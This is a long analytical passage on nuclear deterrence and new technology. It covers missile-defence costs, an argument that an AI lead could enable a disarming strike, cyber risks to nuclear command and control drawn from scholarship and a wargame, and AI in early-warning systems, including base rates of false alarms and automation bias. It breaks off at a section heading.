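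Interceptors in orbit account for most of the larger figure. They would hit missiles in the boost phase, before the warheads and decoys separate, but satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. Each would last only five years, because the thin air at that height drags them down. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), has questioned the budget office's assumptions about the number and type of interceptors.

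Twelve companies are developing prototypes, with flight tests due to begin in 2027. The Pentagon has since dropped several companies from parts of the competition, including SpaceX from control software, the Russian news site The Insider reported, citing Bloomberg. Funding is also uncertain, because Trump requested an extra $18 billion for 2027 but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to provide it. Guetlein has warned that the effort would probably end without that money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. Democrats, who have questioned the project's cost and necessity, take control of Congress in January 2027.

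Even the budget office's $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, yet Moscow and Beijing called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. Their concern is understandable, because a defence that is almost useless against a full attack could be very valuable to a country that struck first. Suppose the United States could shoot down ten missiles. If China launched all 400 of its deployed land-based intercontinental missiles, 390 would get through. But if an American first strike had already destroyed 97 per cent of them, China would have 12 left, and the same defence might stop all but two.

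China made a similar objection when the United States deployed THAAD, a regional missile defence system, in South Korea to defend against North Korea. Beijing feared the system could help the Americans tell real Chinese warheads from decoys. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the Congressional Budget Office's view that the strategic effects of such a shield are unclear, because they depend on how capable rivals think it is and how they respond. A rival that overestimates the shield may build more missiles than it needs.

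### Pimpale's two-to-five-year breakout

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach, and that a large lead in AI could make all these projects affordable at once. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing investment. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the defender would have the advantage.

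He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could be ready for a disarming strike in two to five years, perhaps in the mid-2030s. Submarine surveillance would take two to four years and missile defences three to five. He is assessing whether this is technically feasible, not whether any leader would order an attack. The argument needs several things to be true:

- Either the United States or China gains a large lead in AI and keeps it.
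- AI does most of the design, programming and management, which cuts military costs about tenfold.
- Factories and rocket launches keep up with the new designs.
- The target stays at a peacetime level of alert, with most submarines in port and launchers in their garrisons.
- Missile defences stop whatever survives.

The required lead is much larger than the present one. Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI. If that gap stayed the same, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished a programme lasting several years. He expects that a leader could use its AI to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. That may happen, but his estimate of two to five years starts only after it has.

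Pimpale estimates that a network of 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $20 billion including launch, or $200,000 per interceptor. The table compares his estimate with the budget office's, counting only the cost of filling each network once, without replacements.

| Price per satellite | 7,800 satellites | 100,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million (budget office) | $172 billion | $2.2 trillion |
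| $2.2 million (a tenth of that) | $17 billion | $220 billion |
| $200,000 (Pimpale) | $1.6 billion | $20 billion |

A tenfold saving would make the smaller network affordable for a country that spends more than $800 billion a year on defence. However, that network could engage only ten missiles, fewer than one Russian submarine carries. Pimpale thinks a salvo of ten from a single submarine would require the larger network, which he estimates would cost less than a hundredth of the budget office's figure. He starts from a 1988 estimate of roughly $1 million per interceptor, in today's money, for Brilliant Pebbles, an earlier American plan to put interceptors in orbit.

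The rival could also add missiles. By the budget office's figures, each extra missile in a salvo requires about 780 more satellites, which would cost $156 million even at Pimpale's price. He puts the cost of a missile at only $1 million, although real intercontinental missiles cost much more. The attacker would also be better off if its first strike would destroy most of the added missiles on the ground. Cheaper interceptors would help the attacker, but would not by themselves determine whether it could keep up with the rival's added missiles.

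Production is harder to judge, and Pimpale calls mass production the largest technical uncertainty. The software part of the forecast may come true sooner than he expected, since leading AI models already complete some programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. But engineers still have to test hardware, and much of what factory workers know is not written down for an AI to learn.

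The assumptions about surprise and missile defence also conflict. His plan is most feasible against a country that suspects nothing, but it relies on tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, which he admits would be almost impossible to disguise. A government that watched a rival build them would have several years to send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons, neither of which requires advanced AI. The attacker would then have to find an alerted force, which is much harder.

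### The fallacy of the last move

Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who studies cyber and nuclear policy, warns against the "fallacy of the last move", the mistake of assuming that one side will introduce a new capability and the other won't respond. Forecasts of transparent oceans often contain this mistake because they compare future sensors with today's submarines. Assuming that a decoy will work forever because it fools today's sensors is the same mistake.

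Pimpale argues that the country with better AI would overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent another. This is plausible for software, which engineers can update in days. It is less convincing for satellites, which he expects to take at least a year or two to build and launch, while the defender could cover roads with mesh in a few months. The defender would be slower at sea, since Pimpale thinks a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with very advanced AI. Russia and China might therefore have time to protect their launchers but not to redesign their submarines.

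Winter-Levy and Lalwani also think the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened country can adapt. They think the threatened country will usually adapt in time, because it needs only some of its weapons to survive, so an attacker would have to find nearly all of them. But they take seriously the possibility that very rapid AI progress could open a temporary "window of vulnerability".

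In the most worrying case they describe, a country suddenly becomes much better at analysing the images and signals it already collects, without adding satellites or interceptors. Its rival would see no construction and might not know it had anything to respond to, so the usual cycle of move and countermove would not begin. The attacker would still be relying on software it had never tested in a real first strike, and its armed forces would need time to plan an operation around it.

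A country that fears such a breakthrough may take precautions whether or not one has happened. It might drive its launchers faster or cut radio contact with them. Winter-Levy notes that such measures, like delegating launch authority, could help a nuclear force survive but would also make accidents more likely.

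## What could a cyberattack on nuclear command and control lead to?

An attacker that cannot find every missile might instead use a cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to stop launch orders from reaching them. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks a permanent "kill switch" is fanciful, because the victim would eventually find other ways to send orders, some of which need no electronics. At best, the attacker would have a "pause button" that delayed the orders. Nuclear-armed states probably all have several overlapping command systems, so the delay would be longer for some weapons than for others.

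Even a short pause in command and control could give an attacker time to destroy more launchers. The victim might also have to fire its surviving missiles a few at a time, which would make them easier to intercept. But the attacker could not be sure how long the pause would last, and the victim might not understand what was happening. Most of the danger comes from what the two governments might do in response.

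### Three routes to nuclear use

Jacquelyn Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) distinguishes three ways a cyber operation could lead to nuclear use: deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation and accident. Schneider also led the wargame in which some teams could disable a neighbour's nuclear command.

In deliberate escalation, a government decides to use nuclear weapons to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. An intrusion might tempt the attacker to use them if it believed the victim could not retaliate for the next hour. It might also tempt the victim to use its own weapons while it could still send orders. Schneider thinks it would take little to push a country with a small arsenal, such as North Korea, into using nuclear weapons. In a 2022 law, North Korea threatens to use them if a fatal attack on "important strategic objects" appears to be coming.

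Inadvertent escalation starts with an operation that was not meant to provoke a nuclear response. Suppose one country disables another's radar network to protect its own bombers in a conventional war. If the other country also uses that network to watch for nuclear missiles, it may mistake the blackout for the start of a nuclear attack.

In an accident, no government decides to use nuclear weapons. A crew might misunderstand an order, or a safety device might fail. Fear of hackers can make accidents more likely even if nobody breaks in. Acton points out that a government might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, for fear that hackers could use them to block an authorised one. Raising the alert level or delegating launch authority carries a similar risk.

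In Schneider's account, deliberate escalation is most likely when an attacker is sure what its operation will do, while inadvertent escalation and accidents come from uncertainty. A more complicated network may therefore discourage attackers but also confuse the people who run it.

### How the layout of a network changes the danger

Researchers have disagreed about whether cyber operations make nuclear war more likely, and Schneider thinks this is partly because they have paid too little attention to how nuclear networks are built. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors and command posts, and the links between them. If 20 missile bases are connected only to one command centre, an attacker who disables the centre cuts off all 20. If the bases are also connected to one another, messages can bypass the disabled centre.

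Percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks fall apart, makes this more exact. In a large network wired at random, where each node has k links on average, a large connected part survives until random failures have removed a fraction

1 − 1/k

of the nodes. With two links per node, the network breaks up after losing half its nodes. With four, it can lose up to three-quarters. But attackers choose their targets. The internet copes well with random failures because most of its nodes are small, yet it would suffer much more if someone disabled its largest hubs.

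Schneider combines the layout of a network with entanglement, meaning whether nuclear and conventional forces share it.

| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest risk of inadvertent escalation | Highest risk of accident |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest risk of deliberate escalation | Most resilient, but slowest and most expensive |

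If a command hub serves only nuclear forces, an attacker can be fairly confident what disabling it would do, which makes deliberate escalation more tempting. If the hub also serves conventional forces, an enemy may attack it in a conventional war without intending any nuclear threat. Spreading the work over many shared nodes removes the obvious target, but makes the network so complex that a small fault may have effects its operators did not expect.

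Governments may prefer a less safe design with central hubs, because hubs are efficient and help leaders keep control of the weapons. Schneider's table is a set of hypotheses. It ranks the dangers but does not estimate their size, and outsiders cannot test it against real nuclear networks because their layouts are secret.

### Sensors, weapons and command links

For most of the nuclear age, a few satellites gave warning of missile launches. Losing a few would have been disastrous, but they rarely had conventional duties, so an enemy had little reason to attack them in a conventional war. The United States now combines data from many more sensors, which support both nuclear and conventional operations. Disabling one sensor does little harm because the others can fill the gap. The centres that process the data are more tempting targets. Schneider expects that an attack on a centre's power supply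 would have only a brief effect because the centres have backups, so such an attack would be most useful to a country about to strike.

The United States and Russia have fewer bombers, submarines and missiles than they did in the Cold War, and different weapons may depend on the same satellite navigation system or type of computer chip. A hidden fault in a shared component could disable many weapons at once, which might make an attacker confident enough to strike first. Sabotage of this kind would take years of preparation and be extremely hard to arrange. Schneider is more worried about a weapon on high alert developing a fault during a crisis, leaving its crew to decide within minutes whether the fault is the start of an attack.

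Governments keep the number of command posts small to prevent unauthorised launches. Schneider considers these posts the hardest targets to reach and the most dangerous to lose. The radio, satellite and cable links from command posts to the weapons are more varied, so an attacker would struggle to block them all. Some satellite links also carry messages for conventional forces, so an enemy might attack them in a conventional war.

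She considers corrupted data the most dangerous case. When a sensor stops working, its operators know they have a problem, but false data may look normal. While Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant, it sent reassuring readings to the operators. In a nuclear network, false data could show an attack that was not happening or hide one that was. If operators found that some data was false, they might stop trusting the rest, including correct reports that no missiles were coming.

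Schneider ranks corrupted data above the loss of a command post partly because it is more likely. Nobody has good estimates of the probabilities, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that, in a severe crisis, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone disables a command post, and that half of such attacks would lead to nuclear use. The risk of nuclear use from such an attack is then 1 in 2,000. If there is a 1-in-50 chance of corrupted warning data, and this would lead to nuclear use one time in 20, the risk is 1 in 1,000, which is twice as high.

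She classifies nuclear use caused by corrupted data as accidental, but a leader who launches because a screen falsely shows incoming missiles has decided to launch. By her own definitions, some of these cases would be closer to inadvertent escalation. Better locks on the weapons would not prevent such launches, because the order would be genuine.

### Acton on entanglement

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that a country could start a nuclear war by attacking sensors or communications for purely conventional reasons. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both nuclear missiles aimed at the United States and conventional missiles aimed at targets in Europe. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* reports Acton's example of a war in which Russia attacks these satellites to help its conventional missiles get past European defences.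 Washington could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear attack, a problem Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". American nuclear policy in 2018 explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on NC3.

Acton calls another danger the "damage-limitation window". If a nuclear war seemed likely, the United States would plan to destroy some of the enemy's weapons before they could be launched, which would require working sensors and communications. American leaders who expected to lose those systems might feel they had to act soon or lose the option. Acton later added a preface saying he does not think such an operation would succeed against Russia or China. He worries that leaders in a large war might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not realise how badly it would work.

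Both dangers can exist even if the United States is confident that it could retaliate. They therefore differ from Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and hidden submarines would not remove them.

Malware used in a cyberattack could also spread further than its makers intended. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so the networks for the two are likely to be connected somewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) reports that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other military networks and sensors feed into them or could do so. An attacker would have trouble mapping all these connections, and even the owner may not know them all.

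Some scholars argue that shared systems encourage restraint, since an attacker may avoid a satellite it knows is part of a nuclear warning system. This seems plausible for a well-known satellite early in a war. It is less plausible for a computer network whose nuclear role the attacker doesn't know about, or when the attacker is losing and needs its missiles to get through.

### Why spying can look like preparation for an attack

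Hackers usually have to enter and study a network before they can attack it, and spies do the same. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that a network's operator often cannot tell whether an intruder is there to spy or to attack. Experts may need weeks to work out what malware can do, but a government in a crisis may have only hours. Even if they established that the malware could only copy files, the intruder might use the same flaw to install something destructive.

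Nuclear-armed states have good defensive reasons to spy on one another's NC3, because they want to know whether an attack is coming. But Acton points out that even this kind of spying can look threatening. An intruder that learns where mobile missiles are could help its own forces destroy them. A country usually can't tell whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite, but if it finds an intruder in its network, it knows that at least one defence has failed.

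How alarming the discovery should be depends on how common spying is. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is planning an attack, and that a rival planning one would certainly have broken into its network. If 60 per cent of rivals with no such plan would also have broken in, just to keep watch, the discovery raises the estimated chance of an attack to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 8 per cent

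If the government believes that only 5 per cent of peaceful rivals would take the risk, the same discovery raises the chance to 51 per cent. Leaders who know that their own agencies spy on the rival's NC3 ought to be less alarmed when they find the rival does it too. But such operations are very secret, so some of a leader's advisers in a crisis may not know about them.

The government may also blame the wrong country. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks, so malware found during a crisis with one of them might belong to another. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States found that someone had hacked into its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, a White House official, the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

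In a crisis, a government may even mistake an ordinary malfunction for a cyberattack, because a well-made attack can look the same. Operators may prefer that explanation if they would otherwise be blamed for the failure.

### What 580 players did

The wargame by Schneider and colleagues is the best available evidence of how people might behave if they had an exploit against a rival's NC3. They ran it at military colleges, universities and other sites in several countries. About 71 per cent of the players were American and 73 per cent were men. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only about 15 per cent called themselves cyber experts and 16 per cent nuclear experts. Each team had four to six players, and the researchers assigned the exploits and vulnerabilities at random.

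| Team had | Raised nuclear alert, milder scenario | Used the exploit, serious scenario | Used nuclear weapons, serious scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the serious one, 81 per cent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert and 9 per cent used them. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as leader for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

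A vulnerability in their own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) discouraged some teams from using an exploit against their neighbour's, but only at first. In the milder scenario, teams with both a vulnerability and an exploit were about half as likely to use the exploit as teams with only an exploit. In the serious scenario, they were slightly more likely to use it. One team reasoned that the neighbour had probably already compromised its NC3, so it should attack the neighbour's to gain time. This suggests that countries may not leave each other's nuclear networks alone just because both are vulnerable.

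Many players chose the exploit because they thought it was less likely to escalate the conflict than an air strike or an invasion, and hoped that the neighbour would not know who was responsible. But of the 43 teams that described a campaign against the neighbour's nuclear forces, 19 combined the exploit with other attacks on those forces, such as air strikes or raids. In those cases, the neighbour would have lost contact with its nuclear weapons while they were under attack, and would have been unlikely to see this as a mild response.

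The game provides much more evidence about deliberate escalation than about the other routes. It had no live opponent, so it could not show how a victim would interpret an attack, which matters most for inadvertent escalation. It offers indirect evidence about accidents, because some vulnerable teams handed launch authority to lower commanders or machines. The two countries in the game were equally strong. When the researchers asked players how an unequal rival would have changed their plans, at least 40 per cent said they would have used more cyber operations. The players also had nothing real to lose, which may have made them bolder than a cabinet would be.

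### The record of cyber operations

Real cyber operations have rarely led to military escalation. Schneider reviews studies of past cyber disputes, cyberattacks in conventional wars, wargames and surveys, and finds little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. Scholars have suggested several reasons: the damage is usually limited and temporary, exploits are hard to use as threats, and people react less emotionally to a cyberattack than to a bombing.

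Two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Lonergan (2022) wrote in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that cyberattacks had played a negligible role in the war. In a case closer to nuclear weapons, the Obama administration tried to disrupt North Korean missile tests by attacking command and guidance systems, according to the Cato Institute. North Korea kept testing missiles but did not start a war.

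The United States has recently become more open about using cyber operations in combat. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) quotes officials who said a cyberattack on a connected military system had helped stop Iran from firing at the planes. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly credited US Cyber Command with supporting the mission.

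In January 2026 American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Caine said that Cyber Command and others had layered "different effects" to clear a path for the helicopters, and officials said cyber operations had cut power in Caracas and disrupted radar and handheld radios. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* cautions that the cyber contribution remains unclear. When the United States attacked Iran again in 2026, Caine called the cyber and space commands "first movers" and said they had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors, according to Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026).

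We can learn little from these operations about whether a cyberattack can start a war, because each was part of a military attack that was happening anyway. Neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons. Erica Lonergan told The Record that she would not use the two earlier cases to predict a conflict with China. The operations may also make such a conflict more dangerous. China now has public evidence that the United States disables sensors and communications as it begins an attack, so if Chinese radars failed during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officers would have good reason to expect a missile attack.

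### Does the calm record apply to nuclear systems?

If researchers had a list of 1,000 cyber operations, none of which had led to war, they could use a common statistical rule (three divided by the number of cases) to say with 95 per cent confidence that the risk of war was below 0.3 per cent per operation. Cyber Command alone carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026), so the risk from a typical one must be very small. But the rule applies only to operations like those on the list, and Schneider and colleagues note that no large set of cases involving nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) exists. If the list included no attack on a nuclear network during a severe crisis, researchers could not use it to conclude that such an attack would be safe.

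The reasons for past restraint also apply less well to NC3. Governments can ignore a temporary loss of a website or a power station, but a temporary loss of nuclear command could last long enough for an attacker to destroy the country's nuclear weapons. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calmer times by giving governments a less threatening option than force, but that in an acute crisis, when war seems likely anyway, the advantage of surprise may tempt a government to use them early and so bring the war closer.

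Some evidence suggests that restraint would carry over. Many players with a vulnerable NC3 said the vulnerability made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, and Schneider notes that people have so far been very careful about nuclear false alarms. The record gives good reason to doubt that spying on a nuclear network in normal times would start a war, but it is much weaker evidence about an attack on that network during a conventional war.

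### How AI changes the search for software flaws

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and browser. AI can also do most of the work of breaking in, as it did in the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code. General Rudd, who heads US Cyber Command, told the US Senate in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that the command was using AI to detect threats and to exploit rivals' networks, and that adversaries were using it for similar purposes. He said that many of the command's pilot projects were already affecting operations.

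Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends largely on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws it finds. Suppose both sides learn of a flaw on the same day. If the attacker needs 30 days to write an exploit and the defender needs 45 days to install a repair, the attacker has 15 days to use the exploit. If AI lets the attacker write it in one day and the defender is no faster, the attacker has 44 days. If AI also helps the defender write, test and install the repair in five days, the attacker has only four days.

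Attackers are therefore likely to gain most against organisations that are slow to update their systems. Militaries may be among them, since engineers must carefully test any change to a warning or launch system and cannot switch the system off while they work. But the owner of a nuclear network can use AI to search the source code for flaws before installing it, while a foreign attacker may have to steal a copy. AI also does not connect an attacker to an isolated network, so in the most protected parts of NC3 it probably helps the owner more, if the owner uses it. The conventional networks connected to those parts are more exposed.

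Even if AI helps a state secure its nuclear command and control, its leaders may not feel safer. If engineers repair 190 of 200 flaws, they cannot know that ten remain or whether a rival has found one of them. Acton argues that a government can wrongly conclude that it is under attack simply because it believes an opponent is very good at hacking. Better tools for finding flaws could reduce real intrusions and still make leaders more suspicious when something goes wrong.

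## What changes when AI helps to give warning or to launch?

Computers have helped run nuclear forces since the 1960s. Most of the older programs follow rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, instead finds patterns in many examples. A state could use it to detect an attack, check whether a warning is genuine, draw up options for a leader or, at the extreme, launch weapons without waiting for a human decision.

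### What is publicly known

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). That may already be out of date, because the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the Pentagon was bringing AI into the cybersecurity of NC3, although nuclear uses were a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

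American officials want to use AI more widely, but not to launch weapons automatically. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire argues that AI has to be used throughout NC3, while the president keeps the decision to launch. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that the first nation to use AI fully and responsibly for sensing, planning and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

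Chinese military researchers worry about that advantage. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). They were speculating about the future, and the review contained no official Chinese statement. Other Chinese studies examined how AI could help missiles get past defences, and two military institutes warned that AI could amplify false data. These studies don't show what China's missile force has put into service.

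Even less is public about Russia. Its best-known automated system, Perimeter, dates from the Soviet period. Russia has not pledged to keep humans in control, as the United States, China, Britain and France have. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that how each military is adopting AI is a well-kept secret. Outsiders therefore do not know how often warning software makes mistakes, or what officers would do if it contradicted another sensor.

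AI can also affect nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear command system. According to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, an AI-assisted American intelligence report in spring 2026 wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear weapons parts and nearly led to an operation to board it. An analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report. The title of Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, puts the danger strongly, since a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting. But the mistake resembles one that Shanahan warned about, in which leaders act on an assessment without knowing that AI helped to produce it. He wants intelligence agencies to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. That would be a large task, because the Pentagon's AI platform has about 3 million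 users.

### Why most alarms are false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector will give far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a detector checks for an attack once an hour. It catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one peaceful hour out of every 1,000. The chance that an alarm is real is

a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

where a is the chance of an attack in that hour, d is the chance that the detector catches it and f is the chance of a false alarm in a peaceful hour. If attacks happen once a century on average, a is about 1 in 876,000, and the chance that an alarm is real is only about 0.1 per cent. Over the century, the detector would give about 876 false alarms and one true one.

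The table shows how the answer changes in a crisis or with a second detector. With two detectors, an alarm counts only if both detectors raise it.

| Situation | Chance of attack in the hour | Chance of a false alarm in the hour | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period, one detector | 1 in 876,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Calm period, two independent detectors | 1 in 876,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 53% |
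| Calm period, two detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 1 in 876,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Severe crisis, one detector | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

A second detector helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, which is why the United States and Russia want both satellites and radar to confirm an attack. AI could undermine that independence. If one model combines the satellite and radar data, or if engineers train two models on the same simulated attacks, both sources may be wrong at the same time.

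In a severe crisis, leaders have good reason to take an alarm more seriously. But the 91 per cent in the table is correct only if they are right that the chance of attack in that hour is 1 in 100. If fear has led them to exaggerate the danger and the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the same alarm has only a 9 per cent chance of being real. A better detector would not correct their estimate, because they made it before the alarm.

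### Learning from attacks that never happened

There is no large collection of real nuclear attacks for warning software to learn from, so Horowitz expects engineers to train it on simulated data, which raises the risk of hidden flaws. Satellites have recorded many real missile tests, so software can learn what one launch looks like. But it has no real example of hundreds of launches at once, with explosions, jamming and broken communications. These have to be simulated, and the simulation reflects what its designers expect an enemy to do.

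An enemy can also try to deceive the software. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI would have to resist manipulated input before anyone could trust it with nuclear decisions, and that developers have found this resistance very difficult to achieve. Engineers may be unable to work out why the software has made a mistake.

Testing cannot fully make up for the lack of data from real attacks. By the same rule of three that applies to cyber operations, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a detector gives fewer than one false alarm in a million hours would take 3 million hours without a false alarm, or about 340 years. Engineers could simulate that many hours on fast computers, but they would be testing the detector on the same kind of invented data they used to train it. They could also run it alongside existing systems to learn how it handles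 ordinary days, but they would learn little about how it would perform in a war.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Oko had shown only five missiles, and Petrov expected a real American attack to be much larger. His judgment relied on knowledge about how wars start, which Oko could not use because it only processed signals.

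Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the computer. This may overstate the risk, because Petrov's superiors might have waited for ground radars, which would have found no missiles. But they would have been deciding less than four weeks after the Korean airliner shootdown, when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike.

Another computer program, VRYAN, had added to that fear. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the Soviet Union used it to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and how Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. The biased results contributed to a scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Oko had produced a false alarm, and VRYAN had made any such alarm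 more believable by raising leaders' estimate of *a* in the formula above.

Neither program used machine learning. A modern system might have avoided Oko's particular mistake, but a state that trusted it completely might put fewer officers on watch or leave them out of the process. The next false alarm might then reach leaders without anyone like Petrov to question it.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

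Keeping an officer in the process helps only if the officer is willing to disagree with the computer. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop looking for its errors. Horowitz cites experiments in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not pointed out, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft partly because they trusted the system's identification of targets too much.

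Automation bias can cancel most of the benefit of a better warning system. The detector in the example gives nearly nine false alarms a year. If a sceptical officer catches 90 per cent of them, about 0.88 a year reach the country's leaders. Suppose a new AI system gives only a tenth as many false alarms, but the officer comes to trust it and so catches only 20 per cent of them. About 0.70 a year still reach the leaders, only a fifth fewer than before.

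In Horowitz's theory, trust in a new technology goes through three stages:

1. At first, people expect too much of it, and automation bias is most dangerous.
2. After disappointments or accidents, they trust it too little, even though it has improved.
3. With experience, their trust comes to match its real performance.

Too little trust can also be dangerous. If officers ignore an AI system that correctly identifies a warning as false, they may pass on an alarm they should have stopped. Horowitz compares them to Union generals in the American Civil War, who probably hurt their army's performance by preferring familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. Still, he thinks a little too much doubt could be useful in missile warning, as protection against automation bias.

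The theory implies that AI's effect on stability will change over time. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a speaker similarly suggests that AI in nuclear command could be destabilising early on and less so once people understand it. Moderately fast progress may therefore be the most dangerous, because AI would be good enough for armed forces to adopt while it still had serious flaws. They would not use AI if it improved very slowly, and very fast improvement might let them avoid the worst accidents.

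Horowitz accepts that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through these stages. Nuclear warning may not reach the third stage, because people learn how far to trust a technology by seeing when it succeeds and fails. Officers could learn how often a warning system gives false alarms, but without a real attack they would never see whether it detects one. Developers may also replace the software before officers have much experience with it. Training could help, since Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI are especially likely to trust it too much.

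### How AI could give leaders more time

If AI recognised an attack sooner, leaders would have longer to consider whether it was real and what to do. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower, more careful thought. Leaders with only a few minutes are likely to rely on intuition. Software might also avoid mistakes that tired or badly trained people make.

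AI can save only a little time in detecting a launch, because even China's new warning satellites already deliver an alert within a few minutes. AI could save more time by comparing data from different sensors and explaining why they disagree. It might also catch faults that people would miss. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that faster processing is less valuable against a country with a small arsenal, because there is less data to process.

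A faster process gives leaders more time to think only if they don't use the speed to act sooner. The Chinese researchers who imagined a 90-second American decision saw it as a threat because it might help the United States strike first. An American president might instead spend 90 seconds on the military's analysis and the rest of the incoming missiles' half-hour flight checking whether the attack was real. Chinese leaders could not tell in advance which use the United States intended.

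AI may also speed up conventional war, and a government that fears losing its forces or leaders within hours may adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority. Horowitz gives reasons to expect more caution, since armed forces test their systems, want them to work and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. He thinks many predictions of disaster assume that governments will ignore these strong incentives.

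### Perimeter and the fear of being unable to retaliate

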